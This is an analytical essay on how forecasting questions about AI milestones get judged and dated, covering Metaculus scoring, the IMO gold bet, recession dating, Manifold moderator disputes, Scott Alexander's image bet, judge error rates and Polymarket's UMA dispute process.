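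Backdating also means that people will have kept forecasting after the event date. According to the older question's page, predictions made after the resolution neither gain nor lose points. This would apply equally to a person who read the paper in September and moved their whole forecast to that month and to one who still expected the milestone in 2035.

Earlier forecasts do count, but for less than one might expect. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site averages a forecaster's score over the whole period from opening to the scheduled close, and counts the time after an early resolution as zero:

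final score = average score before resolution × (time before resolution / scheduled time)

If a ten-year question resolves to a date 18 months after it opened, a forecaster who averaged 60 points until then receives 60 × 1.5 / 10, or 9 points.

The zeros stop forecasters from gaming the score. Metaculus gives the example of the question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve YES early but can resolve NO only at the end. If the average covered only the days before a landing, a forecaster could start near 100 per cent and come down later. The high forecast would get full weight if a landing came early, but would be diluted if years passed without one. The zeros remove this advantage by fixing the weight of each day in advance.

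Metaculus allows a question to close retroactively, with full points, only if the outcome does not depend on when the event happens. An early draft of the policy gives the example of a question about whether a rocket launch will succeed, when the launch date is unknown. A question about whether an AI milestone will be reached by a deadline clearly does not qualify, because the answer depends on the timing.

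Stopping the scores at a backdated event date has a less obvious effect on what forecasters should report. Take a question about whether a milestone will arrive by the end of 2027. A forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it has already happened and that a later ruling will say so, a 30 per cent chance that it will happen in the time remaining, and a 50 per cent chance of neither. The chance of a YES is 50 per cent. But today's forecast will count only if the milestone has not happened yet, so the report with the best expected score is

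0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375

or about 38 per cent. Anyone who reads the published figure as the chance of a YES will then be 12 points too low. On a question about *when*, the same reasoning gives forecasters no incentive to put probability on dates in the past. Forecasters on Metaculus' weakly general system nevertheless had about a quarter of their probability on dates already past.

### Why silence does not mean "not yet"

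People tend to read an unresolved question as a sign that the event has not happened. How far that is justified depends on how quickly the arbiter would have recognised the event. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a milestone has already been reached, and a 30 per cent chance that the arbiter would have ruled on it by now if so. The arbiter never issues a false YES. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has happened, given that there is no ruling, is

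(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.07 / 0.97 ≈ 0.072

The arbiter's silence lowers the probability that the milestone has been reached only from 10 to 7.2 per cent. If the arbiter would by now have recognised 90 per cent of milestones actually reached, the probability would fall to 1.1 per cent.

The 30 per cent figure also changes with time. If a laboratory had reached the milestone two years ago, there would have been plenty of time for a paper, a leak or a ruling, so silence since then is fairly good evidence that it did not. Silence is almost no evidence about whether it reached the milestone last month, because there has been little time for any of these to appear.

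### Gradual change and the first day

When an ability improves gradually, there is no particular day on which it was achieved until somebody sets a threshold. But the contest was based on the assumption that the laboratory had built its system on a particular day.

Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude leads shows how much the choice of threshold matters. If it rose in a straight line from 1 to 26 per cent between February and August 2026, it gained about 4.2 points a month, so a threshold of 20 per cent would give a date about ten weeks later than a threshold of 10 per cent. Errors in the measurement also become errors in the date:

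error in the date = error in the measurement / rate of change

If the index could be wrong by 5 points either way, the date could be wrong by about five weeks either way. If the index rose by only one point a month, the same error could put the date off by five months either way. A noisy measurement can also cross the threshold, drop back and cross it again, so the criteria should specify whether one crossing is enough.

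A milestone defined by a threshold can have an exact date even if AI's abilities barely changed around that date. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that this was just enough for a gold medal. It argues that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The date of the first AI gold depended partly on which problems the organisers chose. If they had chosen one more very hard problem, the same models could have missed gold, delaying the milestone by a year.

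### The Olympiad bet

Two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had disagreed years earlier about when this would happen. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. They staked only their reputations. Christiano measured the credit due to whoever was right in bits, by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they had given to the outcome. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, if AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, if it did not.

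Christiano based the terms on an existing challenge that required developers to release their AI as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called that requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle", because a laboratory could have the ability without releasing the system. His figure was for the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano did not require a release, but the system had to exist before the contest so that a developer could not train a later model on the published problems and solutions.

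In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, traders still disagreed about whether results on the 2024 problems could count. One wanted to count a new OpenAI model's performance on them if OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen them. Another replied that the model did not exist before the 2024 contest. Christiano said he would judge only on the 2025 Olympiad.

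In a comment on the same Manifold market, Christiano defined "built before the IMO". The software had to be written, the computing cluster had to exist, and the program and settings for the attempt had to be chosen. The developer could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or run a hundred systems and report the best. Outsiders could hardly check this directly, so Christiano planned to rely partly on when the attempt took place. If it came less than a week after the contest and there was no clear sign of tampering, he would give the developer the benefit of the doubt. After a longer delay he would be more suspicious, since a team with a finished system has no real reason to wait.

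He also conceded that he and Yudkowsky might have been predicting different events. If developers could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, he thought he would have said 10 per cent instead of 8. If Yudkowsky had claimed victory based on such a late attempt, Christiano would not have liked it but would not have thought it "crazy". The market would probably have resolved YES anyway, because its rules required only one of them to acknowledge an AI's success.

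Other markets on the same contest used different dates. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* required reliable publications to report the result within a month of the contest. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* required the system to be public before the contest, to limit how much information about the problems could reach it. A secret model finished in June, tested in July and revealed in October could have met Christiano's condition but failed both others.

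The real case was easier. The contest took place on 15 and 16 July (Epoch AI, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, 2025). OpenAI announced its result on 19 July (Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025), and Google followed on 21 July. Both announcements fell within Christiano's one-week window and the other market's one-month window, although neither experimental model met the public-access condition. According to a later comment under Christiano's post, the main market resolved YES with his confirmation.

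Even the two days between the announcements would matter if a question asked which company reached IMO gold first. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) explains that Google worked officially with the organisers and waited until Monday at their request, while OpenAI worked alone and announced earlier. The order of the announcements therefore doesn't show which model existed first.

Christiano's condition was workable because the Olympiad releases new problems on a known day, whereas AGI has no such day. A developer cannot prepare for the Olympiad problems, and an attempt a few days after their release is good evidence that the system already existed.

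### How economists date a recession

Economists have long dated gradual changes after the fact. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates recessions. It identifies the month when economic activity peaked and a recession began, and the month when activity reached its trough and started to recover. The government does not make these rulings, which Conversable Economist (2020) considers probably wise because the dates have political implications.

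NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee looks at six monthly measures:

- personal income, excluding government transfers such as benefits and adjusted for inflation
- employment on company payrolls
- employment according to a survey of households
- consumer spending, adjusted for inflation
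- manufacturing and trade sales, adjusted for price changes
- industrial production

NBER's dating committee has no fixed formula for combining the indicators, though NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* says that income and payroll employment have carried the most weight in recent decades. If a decline is very deep, that can partly make up for its being short. The committee counted the collapse of early 2020 as a recession even though activity fell for only two months.

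The measures can turn at different times. *The business cycle dating process* describes how employment peaked in June 1990 and industrial production in September. The committee chose July, a "reasonable compromise" that gave priority to measures covering the whole economy, though a different committee could have defended June.

The announcements come months later:

| Peak | Months to announcement | Trough | Months to announcement |
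|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 12 |
| July 1981 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 |
| July 1990 | 9 | March 1991 | 21 |
| March 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 20 |
| December 2007 | 12 | June 2009 | 15 |
| February 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 15 |

The committee announces a peak about 7 months after it occurs, on average, and a trough about 15 months after. It announced only three of the six peaks within six months, so six months without an announcement was weak evidence that the economy was still growing. It announced the peaks of July 1990 and February 2020 after those recessions had ended.

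NBER says its committee waits so that it can be sure a turning point has occurred, and so that government statisticians have time to revise their figures, which helps it pick the right month. Frankel, in *What's in a Recession*, says the committee cares more about being definitive than being fast, because plenty of other people already estimate the odds of a recession in real time. Since its creation in 1978, the committee has not changed a date it announced, although it says it would if it found a mistake.

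Several of these habits would suit AI milestones. An arbiter could keep the event date separate from the ruling date, use more than one measure, and wait for early results to be checked. A ruling by people outside the AI companies and the government would also be easier to trust.

The committee's method of finding dates is harder to copy. Economic activity rises and then falls, so even a disputed recession has a peak month in the data. AI capabilities mostly rise, so a committee dating an AI milestone would have no peak to find and would have to choose a threshold before it could choose a month. The economists can also compare each new case with the twelve turning points they have ruled on since 1980, whereas the first AGI can arrive only once. An AI committee would also lack the regular public statistics that the economists have.

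### For and against backdating

Without backdating, scores depend on how fast the arbiter works. In the contest, if the ruling date counted, a person who bet on the milestone arriving in 2027 would lose because the arbiter finished two weeks into 2028. An arbiter with a preferred outcome could produce it by delaying the ruling. Backdating removes that power and lets the arbiter be thorough, as the recession committee was when it took 21 months to date the trough of March 1991.

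Assigning a date after the fact works well only if somebody can establish the earlier date. The build date is closest to what people mean by "when AI could do this", but the developer holds the evidence for it and might prefer an early date to claim priority over a rival, or a late one to avoid questions about why it kept quiet. A public description leaves a dated document that anyone can find. Metaculus' choice to use the date of the public description is therefore sensible for scoring forecasts, although it dates a secret system to when the public heard about it.

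Backdating is also harder to apply fairly in a market than on a site that scores probabilities. Suppose a trader buys a YES share for 40 cents in May 2027. With no ruling by November, the trader gives up and sells it for 15 cents. In January the arbiter rules that the milestone was reached in June. The trader was right but has lost 25 cents, and the buyer makes 85. Metaculus can leave late forecasts out of the scores, but an exchange would have to unwind months of trades between people who have already spent the money. People with inside knowledge of the AI system could also have bought shares cheaply all summer.

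A long wait also raises the question of when a date becomes final. If the arbiter settles on 2 June and the laboratory's records later show a public talk on 12 May, Clara's forecast turns out to be closer than David's. The parties can reopen the contest, which means any prize could later be reversed, or they can keep a date they know is wrong. MacAskill and Moll chose the second option for their growth bet, which ignores later GDP revisions.

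## What goes wrong when one person decides

An arbiter who can decide afterwards which kind of date counts, or which definition applies, can choose the winner. On Manifold, the person who created the question usually makes both decisions. This works only if the creator is fair, remembers what the question meant and is still available to resolve it.

### A creator who left

A Manifold user called RemNi opened 25 markets on whether AGI would arrive by the end of a given year, from 2023 to 2047. The markets share a description, shown on *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, which says AGI must be able to perform any intellectual task a human can. It lists abilities such as planning, learning quickly and learning from experience, but gives no test for any of them. In an early comment on *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, RemNi explained that no set of criteria had seemed right yet, and promised to stay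 close to the general consensus. RemNi later deleted the account, which left nobody to decide what that consensus was.

The job fell to Manifold's moderators. One of them, dreev, asked traders what to do and disclosed that he was "betting heavily on NO" in these same markets. He first suggested copying the result of Manifold's *AGI When?*, which asks when an AI will pass a long Turing test with expert judges. Traders disliked this for several reasons:

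- One had bet in RemNi's markets precisely because they did not depend on a Turing test.
- Another thought that many humans would fail if the examiners seriously suspected them of being machines.
- A third expected the test to come a year or two late, because the big laboratories train their models not to deceive people.

The criteria of the Turing-test market were also still "in draft form", so it could not have settled much.

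The other candidate was the "drop-in remote worker", a term that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used for an AI that can do a job as a remote employee would. One trader replied that an AI might replace a programmer without learning quickly or from experience, both of which RemNi's description requires. Another proposed counting the share of remote jobs that AI could do. The first trader thought this was a better measure, but objected that it would turn a question about ability into one about logistics.

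When someone asked why the criteria had to change, dreev answered that nobody wanted to change them, only to define phrases like "learns quickly" more precisely. In practice, it is hard to define a phrase more precisely without changing the criteria. People had already bet on their own readings of "learns quickly", and any precise definition would make some of those bets worse.

His own bets complicated the choice further. He expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy, which would favour NO. He therefore described an "ironic bias" towards the Turing test, since choosing it would protect him from accusations of helping himself. Admitting this was honest, but a judge who leans away from their own bet is still letting it affect the definition.

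On 2 November 2025 another moderator, Stralor, added a rule that the markets follow dreev's own Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, which uses the remote-worker idea. If dreev's market rules out a year and every year before it, RemNi's market for that year resolves NO. If dreev's market resolves YES, the moderators will examine the details before deciding. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* has the same rule. An earlier version of dreev's market, *In what year will we have AGI?*, warned people not to trade until they had helped to fix its definition.

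For the deadlines that have passed, this leads to NO, and few traders are likely to mind. Traders had put the chance for 2025 at only 1.1 per cent, and dreev's critics were arguing about what a future YES should require, not claiming that AGI had arrived. The rule will matter more if AGI does arrive, because a YES has to pass two judgements and a NO only one. Suppose each has an 85 per cent chance of recognising a real AGI, independently of the other. The chance of a correct YES is then

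0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

so the risk of a false NO rises from 15 to 28 per cent. In return, a false YES becomes much less likely. The moderators may well have wanted that, but it favours everyone who had bet on NO, including dreev.

### Scott Alexander's image bet

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet with a commenter called Vitor about compositionality, the ability to combine the parts of a description correctly. Image generators at the time could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, they tended to put it on the astronaut. Under the terms given in Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they would give the best available model five prompts on 1 June 2025 and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was "correct in every particular".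 He could choose the model, and the writer Gwern would judge if they disagreed.

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory after counting three of Google's Imagen's prompts as correct. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. One prompt asked for a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. He accepted a robot that was "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer" because it wore a little hat and because the switch to robots had made the prompt harder. Earlier in the post, he had rejected an image by OpenAI's DALL-E 2 because the farmer stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside it.

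Commenters objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had ten of his raters check the images. Only the prompt about a cat in a top hat clearly passed. The raters split five to five on whether a llama had a bell on its tail, and none of them thought the robot looked like a farmer or was inside a cathedral. When Surge asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures alone, nobody guessed a farmer, a cathedral or a bell on a tail. Guessing from the pictures is a good check on a judge who has read the prompt, because that judge knows what to look for and can find it in a few ambiguous pixels.

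Alexander withdrew his claim and apologised to Vitor, in a statement that the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Edwin Chen* preserves. Over the next three years, several people scored new models on the same five prompts:

| Date | Model | Scorer | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge's raters | 1 |
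| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen and his team | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong user | 4 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5 |

The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* scored the images more generously than Alexander did, even though it used only four per prompt and he was apparently looking at the same pictures. By his own count, Alexander had now won, but he could not reach Chen to confirm it, so he let the bet run to its deadline. The June 2025 images left little to dispute. Gwern had to decide that an orange-looking ball counted as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, but Alexander would have won without that ruling.

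The scores differ so much partly because the bet adds up several small judgements. Suppose a model gets one prompt right and narrowly misses the other four, so that it needs two lucky rulings to reach three. If the judge independently lets through one near miss in ten, the chance of a false YES is

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05

If the judge passes three in ten of the pictures that should fail, the chance of a wrong ruling on the whole bet is about 0.35. That is seven times the chance with a judge who is slightly less generous on each picture.

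Even a correct ruling can leave the original argument unsettled. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won on the terms of the bet but denies that AI has mastered compositionality. His 2022 article *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* had asked for a machine that could relate the meaning of a sentence to its parts as well as a five-year-old can, a much broader test than the bet's five prompts. Alexander himself reported that ChatGPT 4o failed on a longer prompt about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven.

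### Where the errors come from

These two cases combine several weaknesses that need different remedies. The most obvious is that the judge has a stake in the outcome. A judge who has bet on NO has a reason to find the arguments for NO convincing when a case is close. The main stake may not be money. Alexander had bet only $100, but he had told a large readership that image models would soon solve these problems, and an early win would have helped him in a long public argument with Marcus.

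A judge with nothing at stake can still suffer from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read a short passage about a little-known event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff did not tell one group the outcome, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had happened.

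| Outcome | Average probability without being told | Average probability from those told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |

In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but the bias remained. The ending they had read also affected which details of the passage they considered important. In another study from 1975, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. Most remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

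Participants in the war experiment estimated how likely something had been, while arbiters of AI questions decide whether something occurred. But to decide that, arbiters often have to estimate likelihood too. The judges of Marcus and Brundage's bet, for example, may have to say whether a task was feasible in December 2027. If they have just watched a model do it easily in March 2028, they will probably find it hard to imagine that the previous model could not. The bias can also favour NO. If AI has changed little by the time of the ruling, a test that looked like a serious sign of intelligence when somebody wrote the question may look like a trick.

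A third problem is that people who grade their own forecasts are inclined to stand by what they said before. The Manifold market *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* lets Leopold Aschenbrenner decide whether his prediction came true, if he comments on it. One trader asked the others how much they had allowed for his "modest incentive to confirm his own predictions".

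The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, faced the same temptation when it graded *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario it published in April 2025 with Alexander as a co-author. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group concluded that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a development the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take about 37 months.

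The group deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering number about itself. Outsiders can recalculate the quantitative part from the same benchmarks. An "on schedule" grade is much harder to check, because it depends on how closely reality has to resemble a paragraph of the story, and the people who decided that had also written the story. This may be why the qualitative grades were more favorable, although some things, such as company revenue, are easier to predict than others.

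A judge's standards can also drift without any motive. A judge who rules on one model in 2022 and another in 2025 has seen thousands of better images in between, and what once looked like a clear success may now look clumsy. Standards can also loosen if the judge grows tired of a question and accepts the next plausible candidate. Writing down examples of a pass and a fail when the question opens would do more to limit drift than a rule against betting.

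Finally, the judge may be unavailable when the question needs resolving. RemNi left, and Chen stopped answering. Manifold's *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur* also seems to have lost its creator. In early 2026 its combined probability for 2023, 2024 and 2025 was still 5.6 per cent, perhaps because nobody remained who could rule those years out. This is more likely the longer a question runs. If a creator has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the site each year, the chance that they are still there after ten years is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent.

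### Why forecasters predict the judge

Two numbers are enough to show what all these errors do to a forecast. Let *p* be the chance that the event happens. Let *a* be the false-YES rate, the chance that the judge rules YES if it does not happen, and *b* the false-NO rate, the chance that the judge rules NO if it does. The chance of a YES ruling is then

*q* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of AGI by the deadline, and the judge has a false-YES rate of 5 per cent and a false-NO rate of 20 per cent. Then

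*q* = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.04 + 0.0475 = 0.0875

or 8.75 per cent. Of that, 4.75 points come from the judge announcing an AGI that does not exist. If this question resolves YES, the ruling is more likely to be wrong than right, even though the judge is correct in 95 per cent of the cases where nothing has happened. With the same judge, the problem shrinks quickly as the event becomes more likely:

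| Chance of the event | Chance of a YES ruling | Share of YES rulings that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.75% | 54% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 6% |
| 80% | 65% | 2% |

At 20 per cent, false YESes and false NOs cancel out, so the forecast is right on average even though the judge is unreliable. Above 20 per cent, false NOs make the forecast too low.

A forecaster who wants a good score has to report *q*, the probability that the judge rules YES, and may improve that score more by studying the judge than by studying AI. If the forecaster reads the year's technical papers and concludes that the chance of AGI is 10 per cent, not 5, the best forecast rises from 8.75 to 12.5 per cent. If the forecaster instead keeps the estimate at 5 per cent but learns from the judge's old blog posts that the judge is easily impressed, with a false-YES rate of 15 per cent and a false-NO rate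 of 5 per cent, the best forecast rises to 19 per cent. For a strict judge, with a false-YES rate of 1 per cent and a false-NO rate of 40 per cent, it falls to about 4 per cent.

A reader of the forecast can try to reverse the calculation:

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

But this requires knowing the judge's error rates, and small changes in them can greatly change the estimated chance of AGI. Suppose the published forecast is 8.75 per cent and the false-NO rate is 20 per cent. The implied chance of AGI is then almost 9 per cent if the false-YES rate is 2 per cent, but only 1 per cent if the false-YES rate is 8 per cent. Nobody knows these rates for AGI, because no judge has yet had a real AGI to assess.

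RemNi's traders reasoned this way without the algebra. When one asked why the price for AGI before 2027 had dropped, another suggested that people had realised the moderators would decide and would be "predictably more conservative" than the creator. A third blamed fading excitement about new models. Both explanations are plausible, and we cannot tell from the price alone which is right. In February 2026 someone posted an article from *Nature* arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence, yet the market stood at 3 per cent afterwards. Under an error model like this one, a price that low makes sense only if traders put the false-YES rate below 3 per cent, so they evidently did not expect an article to persuade the moderators.

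Metaculus' question about Alexander's bet, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), openly depended on one judge, because a model had to win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The page shows a community forecast of 90 per cent from 85 forecasters, but the question resolved NO because Chen accepted two prompts and the bet required three. Alexander reports that prediction-market users had put the chance of a win at 62 per cent, and that some were furious with Chen. Their anger is understandable, but they had agreed to forecast his opinion, and Surge's 2022 report had already shown that he closely checked details such as llamas' tails.

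### How much ambiguity a market can bear

Forecasters disagree about whether this is a serious problem, given that most questions resolve cleanly. Those who aren't worried accept that perhaps 5 per cent of markets end in dispute, and some think the figure for Polymarket is below 1 per cent. They argue that strange rulings will help a trader with positions in thousands of markets about as often as they hurt. Traders can also demand a slightly better price to cover the risk.

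Critics reply that no financial market could work with such a rate. One critic imagines a share that follows Google's value 95 times out of 100 and otherwise follows the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. The share would have a price, but if the price fell, nobody would know whether to worry about Google. The risk also discourages arbitrage, the trading that brings prices on different sites into line. If one site prices YES at 70 cents and another at 80, a trader can buy YES on the first and NO on the second for 90 cents in total, and collect a dollar if both sites rule the same way. But the trader loses the 90 cents if the first site rules NO and the second rules YES. If there is a 10 per cent chance of that and no chance of the opposite split, the expected profit is zero.

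The critics' best point is that disputes are common where an independent forecast would be most useful, on questions whose facts are contested, such as who won a disputed election. A market on a football score rarely ends in dispute, but few people need it to establish the score. AI questions seem particularly prone to dispute. One forecaster guesses that a third of those on Metaculus, and two-thirds on Manifold, contain an ambiguity large enough to move their own forecast by more than 10 percentage points. The guess isn't based on a count, but the gaps in the rules for benchmarks and AGI tests make it believable.

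The relaxed view also depends on the errors being independent, and for AGI they are not. If each of RemNi's 25 markets had a 5 per cent chance of a wrong ruling and the mistakes were unrelated, a trader could expect one or two, and the chance of six or more would be about 0.1 per cent. But one decision about what "learn quickly" means could affect many of the later markets. Holding the same side in all of them therefore doesn't spread the risk of a wrong ruling, and neither does reading them together as a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

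Somebody trading across many subjects can tolerate a few per cent of ambiguity, but somebody who wants to know one thing about AI may not be able to. Errors also matter more when the forecast is low. An error rate of 5 per cent barely affects a forecast of 50 per cent, but it can account for most of a forecast of 8 per cent.

### The case for a single judge

Manifold lets people create a question, bet on it and then decide the answer themselves. James Grugett, who works on the site, recalls that nearly everyone who heard the idea early on thought it was crazy, including partners at the start-up investor Y Combinator. He admits that not every creator acts in good faith, but says the system largely works. The site has more than 130,000 user-created markets, including over 1,000 on AI safety.

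No panel could handle that number cheaply. If three people each spent 15 minutes on every market, the rulings would take

130,000 × 3 × 0.25 = 97,500 hours

or nearly 50 years of full-time work for one person. The creators do it for nothing, often within minutes of the event, and nobody has to approve their questions first. A delay of months over a ruling on a party or a product launch would also cost traders more than an occasional mistake.

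A single judge can be more consistent than a changing group. Traders can read the judge's past rulings and ask about hypothetical cases, and the judge is bound by the answers. For the Olympiad bet, for example, Christiano explained in advance what "built before the IMO" would mean. RemNi's traders no longer had anyone to answer their questions, which dreev gave as a reason for tying their markets to another one.

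The creator also knows what the question was for. Strict wording can defeat that purpose, as it did in a Kalshi contract on whether the US government would forgive student debt. The government announced broad relief, but the contract required a law or an executive order, so people who had predicted the policy correctly lost money. Traders call such a person a "rulescuck", which Alexander defines in *Mantic Monday* as someone who loses an otherwise prescient bet on a technicality. A sensible judge with some discretion can prevent this, and the creator of a vague question is often the only person who knows which outcomes are technicalities.

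Grugett acknowledges that Manifold has a Brier score of 0.168 against 0.111 for Metaculus, where lower is better, but points out that Manifold has many personal questions, which are harder to forecast. The scores therefore don't separate the effect of the judges from the effect of the questions' subjects.

His answer to a bad ruling is that people can stop betting in that creator's markets. That penalty matters to someone who resolves fifty questions a year and wants traders for the next fifty. It is much weaker for AGI, because a creator may have to rule on AGI only once, perhaps twenty years after writing the question. By the time traders discover that the judge was careless, biased or absent, the creator has no later AGI market for them to avoid.

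## Panels, token votes and appeals

A group of judges can outvote a careless member and carry on when one leaves. But if the members share the same interests or rely on the same bad information, they will probably make the same mistakes a single judge would, so it matters who picks them.

### Committees for a single question

Metaculus' question about the first general AI system allows a "special committee" to declare that the system exists. In Manifold's copy of the criteria, the committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses "in good faith", and it decides by majority vote. The criteria don't specify when the author must call a vote, what evidence the members must examine, or who takes over if the author has left the site.

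An author who favours YES needs only one more vote, and chooses both of the other committee members. A scrupulous author might choose one expert who expects rapid AI progress and one sceptic, but would still cast the deciding vote whenever those two disagreed. Either way, the committee may do little more than confirm the author's opinion.

The committee also can't prevent a false YES that arises through a demonstration or a developer's statement, the other two ways to resolve the question. The committee could vote NO in March, and a developer's statement could still resolve the question YES in April. If each of the three routes had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a false YES, the chance that at least one of them did would be

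1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

or 14 per cent. Extra routes make it less likely that a real AGI goes unrecognised, at the price of more false alarms.

Metaculus can already appoint a Resolution Council to rule on an important question. Researchers drafting a list of AI questions for the funder Open Philanthropy proposed making a council part of the question itself. One of their questions is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. China will probably not publish the figure, so the question resolves to the council's best estimate in 2040. Forecasters would be predicting an estimate, but a council that spent weeks studying public budgets and chip purchases could produce a reasonable one.

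A council is less useful when its members know no more than the forecasters. The researchers admitted this about a question on how much of the risk of human extinction comes from the first very large training runs. They wrote that a council could give a number, but that this would rather defeat the point. AGI is an intermediate case. By the time a council met, it would have test results that the forecasters lacked, but no extra information about what "AGI" means.

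### Forecasting what a panel will believe

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs LEAP, the expert panel whose median date for AGI is 2050. One of its questions describes three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Respondents forecast what percentage of LEAP's members will then choose each scenario as the best match for reality. On average, the experts expected 23 per cent to choose "rapid" and 28 per cent to choose "slow".

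This kind of question can be resolved as long as the panel still exists and answers. One of the FRI report's authors defended it, saying that it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts about something nobody can measure directly. However, the forecasters will also be the judges. One member's vote makes little difference on a large panel, but if many members are inclined to stand by their predictions, their votes will push the result toward what they predicted.

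Critics objected that the scenarios themselves include no option for progress slower than "slow". Even in that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. FRI's author replied that members choose the *best* match, so "slow" also covers a world with less progress, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This rule lets members answer the question, but it makes a vote for "slow" hard to interpret. In 2030, one member might choose it because AI had stalled in 2026, and another because AI was doing everything in the description.

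FRI also initially reported the 23 per cent as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose Farah is certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid". George thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of progress so dramatic that everybody chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23 per cent, but only for George is that also the probability of rapid progress.

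George's best single answer also depends on the scoring rule. It is 23 per cent if the score penalises the square of his error, but zero if it penalises the absolute error, because zero is his median. After critics pointed out the confusion, FRI corrected the report in December 2025 to describe the figures as expected shares of the panel.

### How Polymarket settles a dispute

Polymarket lets anybody propose an outcome, and a vote takes place only if people keep objecting. The votes run on UMA, an outside service with its own crypto token. Polymarket gave the steps and typical sums in late 2026 as follows:

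1. Somebody proposes the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If the proposal is correct and nobody disputes it, the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the whole bond.
2. For two hours, anybody can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market resolves.
3. A first dispute starts a second round, with a new proposal and another chance to dispute it.
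4. A second dispute leads to a debate of 24 to 48 hours, during which people submit evidence in UMA's channels on the chat service Discord.
5. Holders of UMA tokens vote for about 48 hours.

A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. Polymarket can add a clarification after trading has begun, and voters should take it into account, but the clarification can't change the question's fundamental intent.

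The $750 bond discourages frivolous disputes only when the stakes are small. Suppose a trader has to dispute both proposals and would lose both bonds, $1,500 in total, if the vote went the wrong way. If a successful dispute would earn the trader $1,000, it is worth trying only when the chance of success is above

1,500 / (1,000 + 1,500) = 0.60

or 60 per cent. If it would earn $200,000, the required chance falls to about 0.7 per cent. A larger bond would help, and the system could accommodate one. OpenZeppelin, a security firm that audited newer UMA contracts, describes how the bond and the challenge period can vary within a registered range.

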